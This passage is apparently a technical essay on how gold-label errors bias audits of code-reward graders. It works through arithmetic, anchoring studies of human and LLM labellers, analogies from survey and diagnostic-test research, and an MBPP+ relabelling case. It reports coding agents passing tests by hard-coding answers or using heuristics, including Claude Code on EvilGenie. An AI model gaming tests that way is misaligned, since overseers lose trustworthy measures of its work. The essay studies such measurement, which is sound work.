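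The blind spot noticeably lowers f* only as the auditor removes the other label errors, so its effect can be mistaken for an improvement in the estimate. Suppose the auditor again requires several labellers to agree on "invalid". Their false-invalid errors are independent, but they all miss the same four accepted hacks. One labeller gives an f* of 65%, two give 5.0% and three give 1.2%. The figure for two matches the true rate by coincidence, because about four mislabelled valid outputs replace the four missed hacks. An auditor who saw the estimate fall with each added labeller might reasonably think it was converging on the true rate, even though the last estimate is well below it.

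### What an overall label accuracy leaves out

Three of the four audits in the first table have labels that are 98.0% accurate, yet their measured rates range from 1.7% to 65%. The audit with 99.9% accurate labels understates f by a factor of nearly five. Knowing that labels are 98% accurate is therefore not enough to determine the size or direction of the error in f*.

Reporting a and b separately would still leave a wide range for f*. With both at 2%, there are 198 false "invalid" labels and two missed hacks, and f* can be anywhere from 1.0% to 69% depending on how the grader judged those items.

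Foody simulates an extreme case by scoring a coin-tossing classifier against labels that are wrong 30% of the time, with all the label errors on cases the classifier also got wrong. On a balanced sample, the classifier appears to err on 20% of each class instead of 50%. If the same number of label errors fell at random, the measured error rate would still be 50%.

The auditor can't recover the pattern of label errors from the audit table, because it depends on the truth about each output, which the table doesn't contain. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives the narrowest range of true error rates that fits a given table when the label-error rates are known but their dependence on the verdict is not. In the random-error audit, the "invalid" pile holds 98 hacks and 198 valid outputs, and the grader accepted 193 of the 296 and rejected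 103. The 98 hacks could all be among the accepted outputs or all among the rejected ones, so the true rate f could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Adding an assumption narrows the range, but f then depends heavily on which assumption the auditor picks. If label errors are independent of the verdict, f is 5%. Obradović also defines a "tendency to wrongly agree", which here would mean that when a label is wrong, the grader is more likely than not to have made the same mistake. At least 99 of the 198 mislabelled valid outputs must then be among the 103 rejected outputs, so at most four of those rejected are hacks. Under this assumption f is at least 95%, and the grader is useless. Both assumptions are consistent with the same 10,000 verdicts and labels.

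The range is much narrower when the auditor can rule out false "invalid" labels. In the audit with a = 0, the pile contains 94.1 real hacks, and the grader accepted one of them. The labeller missed another 5.9 hacks. If the grader rejected all the missed hacks, f is 1.0%, and if it accepted them all, f is 6.9%. The true rate of 5% is within this range, which the auditor can find knowing only the number of missed hacks.

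### Labellers who can see the verdict

Showing labellers the grader's verdict is the most obvious way to make their errors depend on it. People's judgments tend to shift towards a number or answer they have been shown, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how a model's suggestions affect gold labels. In it, 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes, some of them after seeing tags suggested by GPT-4. A majority of five workers decided each gold label. Without suggestions, the workers' labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's tags. With suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against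 the labels it had influenced.

Those workers were not experts, and the themes were deliberately open to interpretation. It is usually clearer whether a program hard-codes its answers, so the effect may be smaller in a grader audit.

Training doesn't remove the effect, though. The annotators in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) were five students who had trained for two months and then annotated English grammar for five more. For 360 sentences, one student annotated from scratch and another corrected the result, while two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that labels grammatical structure. Each parser had 31% to 49% fewer measured errors, depending on the metric, when the gold labels were corrections of its own output. The fifth student, who didn't know the sources, preferred the human-based labels in 57%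 to 64% of the disagreements, so the parser-based labels were probably somewhat worse.

Language models also anchor on earlier verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a failing score. The failing scores were random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a grader audit, the same reaction to a "rejected" verdict would raise a_rej. The average effect on code review was small (0.05 on a five-point scale, against about 0.3 for the other kinds of text). This is mildly reassuring for audits of coding graders, although there were only five code tasks.

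The same researchers tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. On 222 messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right category 21.6% of the time when it judged alone and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's answer. On the other 219, the researchers showed it a wrong category that they had chosen, and it switched to that category in 10.2% of the judgements it had got right alone.

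Anchoring of that strength would not reverse the bias in the main example. If the labeller switched 10.2% of their correct labels where the grader was wrong, and nothing else changed, f* would fall from 65% to 56%. But Kapetanovic and colleagues showed only wrong answers in this test, and f* depends mostly on how the labeller treats right answers. The grader accepted 9,405 valid outputs, and f* falls steeply if seeing the word "accepted" stops the labeller from flagging some of them.

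In a simple model that includes both effects, the labeller copies the grader's verdict on a random share of outputs and judges the rest independently, with a 2% error rate. f* is 53% when the labeller copies 10% of the verdicts and 22% when the labeller copies half. It falls below 5% only once the labeller copies about 86%.

Real labellers are more likely to defer to the grader when they are unsure, and then much less copying is enough. Suppose the labeller is sure and right about 96% of outputs of each kind and guesses on the remaining 4%. Guessing produces the same 2% error rates as before and an f* of 65%. If the labeller follows the grader instead of guessing, there are no mistakes on accepted valid outputs, so a_acc is zero and f* is 4.0%. This labeller passes the threshold of 361 by copying the grader only on the doubtful 4%.

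Showing the labeller the verdict reduces the wrong labels from 200 to 20, and even Kapetanovic and colleagues cite evidence that earlier scores can help people whose own ratings are noisy. But f* lands near the truth only because the labeller was unsure about few of the accepted hacks. If four of the five were among the doubtful cases, following the verdict would hide them and f* would be 0.9%. The auditor would then be relying on the grader's verdict for the outputs where an independent opinion mattered most.

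### Shared tests, shared candidates and shared training data

Labels can follow the grader's verdict even when the labeller never sees it, if the labeller relies on something the grader also uses. Test suites are a common case. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark built from programming problems, let coding agents read most of the tests for each problem and held back a random 30% (at most ten). The visible tests can serve as the grader and the held-out tests as the gold label. On 145 problems with clear specifications, Claude Code produced seven solutions that passed the visible tests while hard-coding answers or using a heuristic that didn't solve the general problem. Three of the seven also passed the held-out tests, because the suite covered the possible inputs poorly and both sets of tests had the same gaps. This gives a b_acc of 43%, based on only seven cases.

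The held-out tests caught the hard-coded answers, and the three hacks they missed were all heuristics. The missed-hack rate of labels based on these tests therefore depends on which kind of hack the model produces more often. There may also have been more than three misses, because Gabor and colleagues assumed that solutions no detector had flagged were legitimate, apart from a spot check.

What the labeller sees can also depend on the grader. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) checked several string-matching programs against human judgement of whether titles recommended by language models existed in a shop's catalogue. In an early round, the annotator chose from candidate entries supplied by one of the matchers under test. When that matcher failed to find an existing title, the annotator never saw the right entry and agreed that the title was missing.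 The matcher's measured recall was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes.

In this audit's terms, every false "invalid" label fell on an output that the grader had rejected. If all 495 rejected valid outputs in the main example were mislabeled this way, the measured valid-acceptance rate would be almost 100% and f* would be 0.8%. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate index of candidates, but half of it used the same kind of text similarity as some of the matchers, so the new labels still depended partly on those matchers.

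Bias from shared training data is harder to trace. The two parsers in Berzak and colleagues' experiment used different algorithms but had learned from the same collection of annotated sentences. Each parser made 11% to 24% fewer measured errors when scored against gold labels that students had made by correcting the other parser's output than when scored against the human-based labels. If an auditor had hidden one parser's output and let labellers start from the other's, the labels would still have favoured the hidden parser.

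Some of that gain may be deserved. The judges preferred the human-based alternative 52% to 58% of the time when a student had approved an annotation that both parsers produced, compared with 74% to 85% when only one parser had produced it. Agreement between two similar systems is some evidence that they are right, but an auditor can't easily tell whether they agree because they share a mistake.

### What blinding removes and what it leaves

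Blinding a labeller means hiding the grader's verdict, score and explanation until the label is final. It removes anchoring on the verdict and takes almost no extra work. Warning the labeller to ignore the verdict is less effective. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, its average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages disappeared, but the warning didn't reduce anchoring on a numerical scoring task. They recommend leaving the information out wherever the workflow allows.

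*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, includes a blinded audit of its language-model judge. Annotators saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the judge's score or reasons. They called 22 of 225 accepted answers wrong and 9 of 225 rejected answers right. However, they used the same reference answers and instructions as the judge, so if a reference answer was wrong, blinding would not have stopped them from making the same mistake as the judge.

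(The equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers also mean that an auditor can't read f* straight from these counts. They give 22/238, or 9%. If the judge accepted 30% of all answers, the reweighted rate would be 4%, and if it accepted 80%, it would be 29%.)

Hiding the answer key as well would remove that dependence but would make the labels much less reliable. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that language-model judges separated known-correct from known-wrong answers far less clearly when they didn't have the correct answer. It also found that judges changed their ratings of an answer once they could see context from its peers, and it criticizes evaluators for often not reporting what a judge saw. In clinical trials, researchers decide in advance what the person assessing an outcome may know. An auditor could do the same by listing what the labeller sees and which of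 those items the grader also used.

Blinding can't remove a weakness that the labeller and the grader share. In the compliance experiment, GPT-4.1 repeated the earlier classifier's wrong category on 65.8% of its errors without having seen it. In *BAITBENCH*, people using a blind interface labelled hard cases of possible reward hacking. Two language-model judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, and the human label contradicted both judges on 5 of them. *BAITBENCH* deliberately selected hard cases, so this result doesn't estimate how often the judges share a mistake in general.

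Checking afterwards whether the grader's verdict anchored labellers requires care. Ravikumar's labelling form displayed the verdict of the language-model judge under evaluation. He later relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden and reproduced 94.9% of the original labels. But the second form also changed some of the candidate entries, so he couldn't separate the effects of the two changes, and the sample had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. He concludes that the two sets of labels agree closely but that anchoring remains possible.

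A more direct check is to measure the four error rates separately. The auditor can estimate a_acc from known-good items that the grader accepted, and a_rej from known-good items that it rejected. Confirmed hacks that the grader rejected, which are usually the easiest hacks to find, give b_rej. Measuring b_acc is harder because it requires accepted hacks that someone has confirmed without relying on the grader or the labeller, and the main example contains only five accepted hacks among its 10,000 outputs.

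## The same arithmetic in diagnostic tests and surveys

The formula for f* applies beyond reward graders, because the same bias appears whenever someone measures how often an event happens within a small group and makes mistakes about who belongs to it. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) describes a large US survey of young people in which 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy (0.8%) reported a virgin pregnancy. The true number is presumably close to zero, so wrong answers from fewer than 1% of the women probably account for the whole category.

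The same problem was central to two better-known disputes, one about non-citizens voting in US elections and the other about chest scans in the first months of the COVID-19 epidemic.

### Non-citizen voters in an election survey

*Do non-citizens vote in U.S. elections?* (Richman, Chattha and Earnest, 2014) used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), an internet survey of 32,800 people in 2008 and 55,400 in 2010. About 1% of respondents described themselves as non-citizens, who are legally barred from voting in almost all US elections. Of the 339 self-described non-citizens in the 2008 survey, 38 said they had voted, matched a record of a vote, or both, including five who did both.

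The researchers' best estimate was that 6.4% of non-citizens voted in 2008 (1.2 million votes) and 2.2% in 2010. They concluded that the 2008 votes had probably given Senate Democrats the 60th seat they needed to overcome filibusters. They warned that the data would be worthless for this purpose if most of the apparent non-citizen voters were citizens who had misstated their status, but argued from the voters' race, location and attitudes that they were not.

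In 2015, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that misstated citizenship could explain the entire result. They imagine a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which one citizen in a thousand mistakenly reports being a non-citizen. About 19 citizens then join the non-citizen group, which grows to 519. If 70% of citizens vote and no non-citizens do, that group will contain 13 voters, or 2.5% (the paper prints 2.8%).

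The table below has the same layout as a grader audit, with the matching audit terms in brackets.

| | Voted (grader accepts) | Did not vote (grader rejects) |
|---|---|---|
| Says "citizen" (label "valid") | W: 13,637 | X: 5,844 |
| Says "non-citizen" (label "invalid") | Y: 13 | Z: 506 |

Citizens correspond to valid outputs and non-citizens to hacked ones, so h is 2.5%. Stated citizenship is the gold label, with a false-invalid rate a of 0.1%. The valid-acceptance rate t is the 70% turnout among citizens, and the true false-positive rate f is the turnout among real non-citizens, which is zero here. The measured rate f* is 13/519. All 13 people in cell Y are citizens, just as most of the apparent false positives in the audit of 10,000 outputs were valid solutions.

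The false-invalid rate is 0.1%, compared with 2% in that audit, and the bias is only 2.5 percentage points. But the United States has about 19.4 million adult non-citizens, so 2.5% would amount to nearly half a million votes. Under the same assumptions, the real 2008 survey would include about 32 citizens who misreported themselves as non-citizens, 23 of them voters. Richman and colleagues' estimate of 6.4% corresponds to 21 respondents.

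To check whether 0.1% was realistic, Ansolabehere and colleagues looked at people who had answered the citizenship question in both 2010 and 2012. They use a panel of 18,878 people, while Good Authority's *Methodological challenges affect study of non-citizens' voting* (2014) puts the number re-interviewed at 19,533. In both analyses, 105 people called themselves non-citizens in 2012, and 20 of them had called themselves citizens in 2010. People rarely lose their citizenship while living in the United States, so at least one of each person's two answers was presumably wrong. Twenty people is about 0.1% of either total.

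The panel also had voting records for 2010.

| Answer in 2010 | Answer in 2012 | Respondents | Validated votes in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-citizen | Non-citizen | 85 | 0 |
| Citizen | Non-citizen | 20 | 3 |
| Non-citizen | Citizen | 36 | 1 |

All four votes came from people whose answers had changed. Some of the 36 may have become citizens between the two surveys, but Ansolabehere and colleagues think the one voter among them was probably a citizen all along. They conclude that the likely rate of non-citizen voting is zero.

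### The original authors' reply

Donald Trump quoted the 2014 study during his 2016 campaign. Richman (2016) stood by the study in *Some thoughts on non citizen voting* and encouraged people to read the critiques. *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample* (Richman, Earnest and Chattha, 2017) replies more fully, with several arguments.

A sample of 85 people is too small to establish that the rate of non-citizen voting was zero. If 1.3% of non-citizens had voted in 2010, as the full survey for that year suggested, a sample of 85 would contain no voters about a third of the time. Finding no voters among 85 people is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate up to about 3.5%.

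The reply also points out that few of the people with inconsistent answers voted. If the 20 who switched from "citizen" to "non-citizen" had been ordinary citizens, about 14 of them would have voted, but only three did. The chance of so few is less than one in a million. Ansolabehere and colleagues had noticed a similar shortfall, with four voters where they expected 13, and took it as a sign that misreporting could easily account for all four. But such a large shortfall also suggests that one of their assumptions is wrong. Under their assumptions, the full 2010 survey should include about 38 citizens who voted but misreported themselves as non-citizens, yet voting records showed only seven voters among all the self-described non-citizens.

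Richman and colleagues infer that many of the switchers were non-citizens who had claimed citizenship in one survey to avoid admitting to something illegal. Alternatively, citizens who tick the wrong box may be less likely to vote than other citizens, perhaps because they pay less attention to politics. The rate of label errors would then differ between voters and non-voters. If all 20 switchers were citizens, the misreporting rate was about 0.02% among citizens who voted and 0.3% among those who didn't. A labeller would produce the same pattern by being 13 times as likely to mark a good output as bad if the grader had rejected it. Errors with this pattern cause less bias than random errors would, but they still cause some, because the measured turnout in the 2012 group is still 3 in 105.

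Richman and colleagues used a third round of the panel, in 2014, to estimate separate error rates for citizens and non-citizens. Of 9,430 people who had twice said they were citizens, four said in 2014 that they were not (0.042%). Of 26 people who said they were non-citizens in both 2012 and 2014, three had said they were citizens in 2010. Non-citizens therefore seem to misstate their status far more often than citizens do, whereas Ansolabehere and colleagues had assumed equal rates.

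Using the lower rate for citizens, 0.042%, Richman and colleagues calculated a 0.017% probability that misreporting explained all 32 validated voters among the self-described non-citizens in the 2012 survey. However, their figures imply that about 15 of the 32 would be misreporting citizens, so nearly half of the apparent effect would still be label error. The calculation also treats 0.042% as exact, although it comes from four people. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about 0.11%. At that rate there would be about 40 misreporting voters, enough to explain all 32.

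Their strongest evidence is the voters' opinions. Only 22% of the 32 voters wanted more patrols on the Mexican border, compared with 32% of the self-described non-citizens who hadn't voted and 57% of all citizens. *Non-Citizen Voting Revisited* (2020), which criticises both sides for unclear analysis, calls this comparison probably the best evidence for the original claim. The comparison is weaker evidence if the misreporting citizens were immigrants, as 12 of the 20 switchers had said they were. Naturalised citizens, 45% of whom wanted more patrols, are closer in opinion to non-citizens than citizens as a whole are, and on most other questions a sample of 32 is too small to tell naturalised citizens and non-citizens apart.

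These data don't safely support a rate of either 6.4% or zero. Good Authority says that the inconsistent answers don't disprove the 2014 claim, but that the CCES is probably the wrong survey for testing it. Asking about citizenship twice works like requiring two labellers to agree on "invalid". It removes most of the misreporting citizens, but the 85 people who remain are too few to measure a rate of 1% or 2%.

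Even the results for those 85 are open to dispute, because voting records contain errors too. One of the 85 matched a record of a vote in 2012, but Ansolabehere and colleagues think the record belonged to someone else, since she had said in both surveys that she wasn't registered. An auditor would face the same problem if the logs attached the grader's verdict to the wrong output.

### Chest scans scored against a swab test

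In early 2020, Ai and colleagues compared two ways of diagnosing COVID-19 in 1,014 patients in Wuhan: a chest CT scan, which shows lung damage, and RT-PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. RT-PCR served as the reference. *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* reports that 601 patients tested positive on RT-PCR. *Role of Chest Computed Tomography versus Real Time Reverse Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* reports that 21 patients were positive only on RT-PCR and 308 only on CT. Together with the total number of patients, these counts determine every cell of the two-by-two table of CT and RT-PCR results.

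| | CT suggests COVID-19 (grader accepts) | CT does not (grader rejects) |
|---|---|---|
| RT-PCR positive (label "valid") | W: 580 | X: 21 |
| RT-PCR negative (label "invalid") | Y: 308 | Z: 105 |

The CT scan's measured sensitivity was 580/601, or 97%, and its measured specificity was 105/413, or 25%, so its measured false-positive rate was 75%. Infected patients correspond to valid outputs, because they were the majority of those tested, and uninfected patients correspond to hacks. An infection that RT-PCR missed therefore corresponds to a valid output labelled invalid. If the scan detected that infection, the patient was counted in cell Y as a false positive.

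RT-PCR missed many infections. *Role of Chest Computed Tomography* also describes a study by Fang and colleagues of 51 patients whose infections RT-PCR eventually confirmed. The first swab was positive in 36, and the other 15 needed two to four tests. *Radiological approaches to COVID-19 pneumonia* cites a sensitivity of 60% to 70%. The false-invalid rate a was therefore perhaps 30% to 40%, far higher than in the grader examples.

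Suppose RT-PCR never called an uninfected patient positive, and CT detected 97% of the infections RT-PCR missed, the same rate as for the infections RT-PCR found. CT's true false-positive rate then depends on RT-PCR's sensitivity as follows.

| Sensitivity of RT-PCR | Infections missed by RT-PCR | Of these, CT positive | Patients truly uninfected | CT's true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
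| 100% | 0 | 0 | 413 | 75% |
| 80% | 150 | 145 | 263 | 62% |
| 70% | 258 | 249 | 155 | 38% |
| 65% | 319 | 308 | 94 | 0% |

At a sensitivity of 70%, about four in five of the scan's apparent false positives would be real infections, and at 65%, all of them would be. The correction therefore depends heavily on the sensitivity, which nobody had measured in these patients.

A sensitivity of 60%, at the bottom of the published range, is impossible under these assumptions, because CT would have had to detect about 387 missed infections and cell Y contains only 308 patients. Either RT-PCR performed better than that in Wuhan, or it tended to miss the same infections as CT. The second explanation is plausible because RT-PCR can give false negatives early in the disease, when a patient's lungs may also look normal (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). If the two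 tests did tend to miss the same infections, more of the 308 were genuine false positives than the table implies. Pavlou and colleagues use the study as their example of bias from an imperfect reference, and report that Ai and colleagues warned that a single RT-PCR test might have made CT's specificity look too low.

Other studies found higher specificities against the same reference. *A meta-analysis of accuracy and sensitivity of chest CT and RT-PCR* combined 60 studies with 5,744 patients and estimated specificity at 46% (confidence interval 29% to 63%). Individual results ranged from 25% in Wuhan to 56% in an Italian study and at least 80% in a Japanese study of 21 patients. Missed infections could produce this spread, since they make up more of the negative results where infection is common. But the hospitals also differed in which patients they scanned and how radiologists read the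 scans, so the spread alone is weak evidence for that explanation.

### What prevalence does to measured accuracy

In medical terms, a higher hack share means a more common condition, which lowers a test's measured specificity. Omurtag and Fenton studied mostly abnormal brain recordings from emergency patients whose mental state had changed. Specialists first read each recording with the patient's medical information, and this reading served as the reference. Other specialists later reread the recordings without that information.

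After allowing for disagreement between readers, they estimated the specificity of the second reading under different assumptions about the first. If the first reading was right about 98% of both abnormal and normal patients, the specificity was 68%. Lowering the first reading's accuracy to 90% for abnormal patients raised the estimate to 81%, but doing so for normal patients raised it only to 70%. Abnormal patients were the more common class, so mistakes about them correspond to valid outputs labelled invalid. Mistakes about normal patients correspond to missed hacks, which again affect the estimate much less.

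Foody extends his example of an 80% accurate classifier and 10% label errors to a higher prevalence, and to label errors that coincide with the classifier's. His positive class is the rare one, so it corresponds to invalid outputs, and a positive classification is a rejection by the grader. His false negatives are therefore the grader's false positives (cell Y). The table translates his results for 1,000 cases at 10% and 30% prevalence into the grader's terms. "Shared" means every label error falls on a case the classifier also got wrong.

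| Invalid share h | Label errors | W | X | Y | Z | f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 720 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 10% | Independent | 650 | 170 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10% | Shared | 730 | 90 | 10 | 170 | 5.6% |
| 30% | None | 560 | 140 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| 30% | Independent | 510 | 150 | 110 | 230 | 32% |
| 30% | Shared | 590 | 70 | 30 | 310 | 8.8% |

The true false-positive rate is 20% in every row, and both kinds of error distort the measured rate more when invalid cases are rarer. When 10% of cases are invalid, the true share of acceptances that are false is 2.7%, but the measured share is 12% with independent errors and 1.4% with shared ones.

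The number of cases labelled invalid doesn't show which kind of error is present. At 10% prevalence it is 180 for both kinds, so an auditor would overestimate the hack share by the same amount in each case but misjudge the grader in opposite directions. The overestimate can be much larger when cases are rarer and the reference is worse. Foody finds that a prevalence of 1% appears more than 18 times too high when 18% of the labels are wrong.

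Shared errors also make a test look better by measures that combine both classes. At 10% prevalence, the classifier's true overall accuracy is 80%, but it appears to be 90% with shared errors and 74% with independent ones. Foody's shared case is the most extreme possible because all the label errors coincide with the classifier's, which would rarely happen with real labels.

### How medicine describes an imperfect reference

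Medical researchers have separate names for several of the ways a reference can go wrong. Pavlou and colleagues use "misclassification bias" for errors in the reference itself, and "diagnostic review bias" for cases where the person interpreting the reference knows the result of the test under study. Their example of the second is a study comparing ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins. The study's report gave no indication that doctors had read the X-rays without knowing the ultrasound results.

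Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests use a third term, "incorporation bias", for a reference that includes the test being scored. In one study of scans for blocked brain shunts, the reference was the surgeon's decision to operate, which the surgeon made after looking at the scans. Berzak and colleagues' students made gold labels by correcting a parser's output, so those labels had the same flaw.

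Epidemiologists often say that random errors bias results "towards the null", meaning that the errors make an association, such as the gap between a grader's t and f, look weaker than it is. Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, shows that this rule can fail when a test has more than two possible results. He added random measurement error to the results of a blood test for brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from 126 infected and 656 uninfected cattle and water buffalo.

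The test's overall ability to separate infected from uninfected animals fell, as expected. But the likelihood ratio for scores in the second-lowest of four bands moved further from the null value of 1, from 0.68 to between 0.24 and 0.43. This ratio compares how often infected and uninfected animals get such a score. Fosgate put the errors in the test instead of the reference, so his figures don't apply directly to gold labels. They still give reason for caution about graders that give partial credit, because the simple results about f and t assume that the grader only accepts or rejects.

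Some statisticians no longer treat any test as error-free. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) uses a latent class model, which treats each patient's disease status as unknown and estimates it from their results on several tests. The method assumes that all the tests measure the same condition. A similar method for graders would fail if one label recorded whether the answer was correct and another whether the AI model had done the task honestly.

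## A coding test suite whose apparent false positives were half label errors

Short programs are easier to recheck than survey answers or old swabs, because anyone can rerun them and compare the result with the instructions. In July 2026 Zhang rechecked every apparent false positive in a set of training runs on MBPP ("Mostly Basic Python Problems"), a set of short exercises such as finding the longest run of capital letters in a string. Zhang could confirm that the code was wrong in only 47.57% of them. Gupta and Joshi cite this audit.

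### From 2,821 apparent false positives to 1,342

The grader was MBPP's original test suite, which has about three tests per task. The gold label came from MBPP+, an extended suite with 35 times as many tests, or about 105 per task. MBPP+ comes from EvalPlus, a framework for evaluating generated code. A program that passed the original tests earned a reward. If it then failed the MBPP+ tests, it counted as an apparent false positive.

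Zhang trained three small models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on 250 MBPP tasks. Training used GRPO and ran for 400 steps, with five random seeds per model. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward, and the other used the MBPP+ tests. The most thorough audit covers the Qwen model trained on the original tests. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none, so the invalid outputs here are failed attempts to solve the tasks.

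The five Qwen runs produced 2,821 apparent false positives. Zhang's paper calls this 8.82% of rewarded outputs in one passage and 8.82% of all outputs in another. Its other figures fit the second reading. The published counts and pass rates imply 32,000 outputs, of which about 18,800 earned a reward, so apparent false positives made up 15.0% of the rewarded outputs. That agrees with the 14.5% and 15.2% that Zhang reports for the first and last quarters of training. (One pass rate quoted elsewhere in the paper would put the share nearer 18%.)

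| Qwen model, original tests as reward | Outputs | Share of rewarded outputs | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | about 18,810 | 100% | 58.8% |
| Of these, failed MBPP+ | 2,821 | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Of these, confirmed as wrong code | 1,342 | 7.1% | 4.2% |

So after correction, 7.1% of acceptances are false, less than half the share calculated from the uncorrected labels. Treating 8.82% as the share of acceptances that are false would give a corrected figure of 4.2%, which is too low.

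Gupta and Joshi also quote a rate of 15.30%, from samples that Zhang drew before training. This is another false share of acceptances, because its denominator is the samples that passed the original tests, but their description could lead readers to mistake it for f*.

About 16,010 outputs failed at least one of the two suites, and the original tests had accepted 2,821 of these, so f* is roughly 17.6%. If every output the original tests rejected was really wrong, and the 1,479 unconfirmed outputs were all valid, the true rate f would be 1,342 out of 14,531, or 9.2%.

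On these assumptions, MBPP+ rejected about 8.5% of the valid programs that the original tests had accepted, compared with a false-invalid rate of 2% in the constructed audit of 10,000 outputs. These label errors only doubled the measured false-positive rate, instead of multiplying it by thirteen as in the audit, because about 45% of the outputs were wrong.

### How a longer test suite rejects good code

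Zhang sorted the false labels into four groups by cause. The simplest cause is a wrong expected answer in the tests. MBPP+ gets its expected answers by running a reference solution, so a bug in the reference can put wrong answers in the tests. In task 806, the exercise about capital letters, the reference overwrites its running maximum instead of keeping the larger value. For the string "Aaa" it returns 0, although the right answer is 1. Of the task's 102 MBPP+ tests, 48 expect a wrong answer.

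A test can also use an input that the task rules out. Task 267 requires an integer input, but three of the MBPP+ tests supply a decimal such as 1000000.0. A program written for integers crashes on these inputs, while the reference solution happens to run on them. Faulty tests caused all 97 apparent false positives on this task.

The third cause is a convention in the reference that the instructions don't mention. Task 639 is to write a program that removes names beginning with a lowercase letter. The reference also removes any name whose remaining letters aren't all lowercase, so a program that follows the instructions fails 38 of the 111 tests. This accounts for 73 apparent false positives. OpenAI found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Pro.

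Some of these cases have no right answer. Task 771 asks whether an expression is balanced, and one MBPP+ test supplies an empty string, which the instructions don't cover. Of the task's 81 apparent false positives, 60 failed only that test. Zhang classed these 60 as ambiguous. If Zhang had called them wrong, the confirmed share would be 49.7% instead of 47.6%.

The last cause is a time limit. On task 781, the original tests accept correct but slow programs, which run out of time on the large inputs in MBPP+. Zhang's counts imply that 76 of the 78 apparent false positives on this task were excused. A developer who wanted the reward to favour fast code might reasonably have counted those 76 programs as failures.

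These faults remained after earlier repairs. In April 2024 the maintainers cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 because some of the tests EvalPlus inherited from MBPP were wrong. The maintainers expected this to raise models' pass rates by about four points. In June they corrected three more reference solutions. Zhang used the version released that October.

Running each test on a solution known to be correct is a common safeguard, but it would not have caught these label errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes using this check on tests that a language model wrote to strengthen weak test suites. Of 105 tests, 65 failed the check, often because the test had inverted what the code was supposed to do. But if a test's expected answer comes from the reference solution, the reference will pass the test even when both are wrong, so the check needs a correct solution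 from another source.

The fact that every program fails MBPP+ on a task also isn't enough to show that the test is faulty. Zhang found that models trained with five different seeds could all adopt the same wrong convention, which produces the same pattern.

### Two failed samples and three estimates

Zhang originally planned to check the labels on a small sample before training began, not to classify every output. The first check was a blind reading of 24 apparent false positives, and 8 of the verdicts depended on peculiarities of the test suites. The scoring software was working properly, since it agreed with the official EvalPlus software on all 24. Zhang declared that check void and ran a second on 20 outputs that an improved procedure had labelled as definitely wrong. The evidence overturned 6 of those labels, and a later review suggested it should have been 7.

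The 33% and 30% come from outputs sampled from only five tasks, which Zhang had picked because they produced many apparent false positives, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole set. Figures already in the plan also implied that the second check had only about a 1% chance of passing, which Zhang calls a design error. Zhang then added a rule that any future check must have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labels are sound.

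After the second failure, Zhang stopped sampling and wrote explicit rules for each task to classify all 2,821 outputs. The rules went through four versions, and the share of confirmed wrong code fell as Zhang found more faults in MBPP+.

| Stage of the rules | Confirmed as wrong | Share of 2,821 |
|---|---|---|
| First version | about 1,942 | 68.84% |
| Intermediate | about 1,690 | 59.91% |
| Final | 1,342 | 47.57% |

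Each new rule could only remove outputs from the set counted as faulty. Zhang wanted to know whether the grader had rewarded real bugs, and every revision made that harder to show, so Zhang trusts the final figure more than the earlier ones.

That is a good defence against the suspicion that Zhang adjusted the rules to get a striking result, but it doesn't show that the search for faults was complete. The last drop was larger than the one before it (348 outputs, compared with 252), so the estimate hadn't settled when the revisions stopped. The procedure also didn't protect against excusing too much. One person made all the rulings, and a rule too generous to the models would have lowered the share just as a correct one did.

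Some independent evidence supports counting the remaining outputs as errors. Zhang asked two much stronger language models to read programs from the DeepSeek and Llama runs without executing them. GPT-5.6 rated a confirmed-wrong program as more suspect than one that had passed both suites about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 89% of the time. The 89% figure is safer because GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed part of the project's code. The confirmed-wrong programs seem to differ from good ones, but the comparison left out the excused programs, so it doesn't settle the dispute over where to draw the line between those and the confirmed errors.

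### Label errors that cluster by task

Zhang also calculated the confirmed share for each task, and these shares averaged 80.8%. So on a typical task, the gold labels were mostly right about which accepted programs were bad. The pooled share was only 47.57% because a few tasks with faulty tests produced many false labels.

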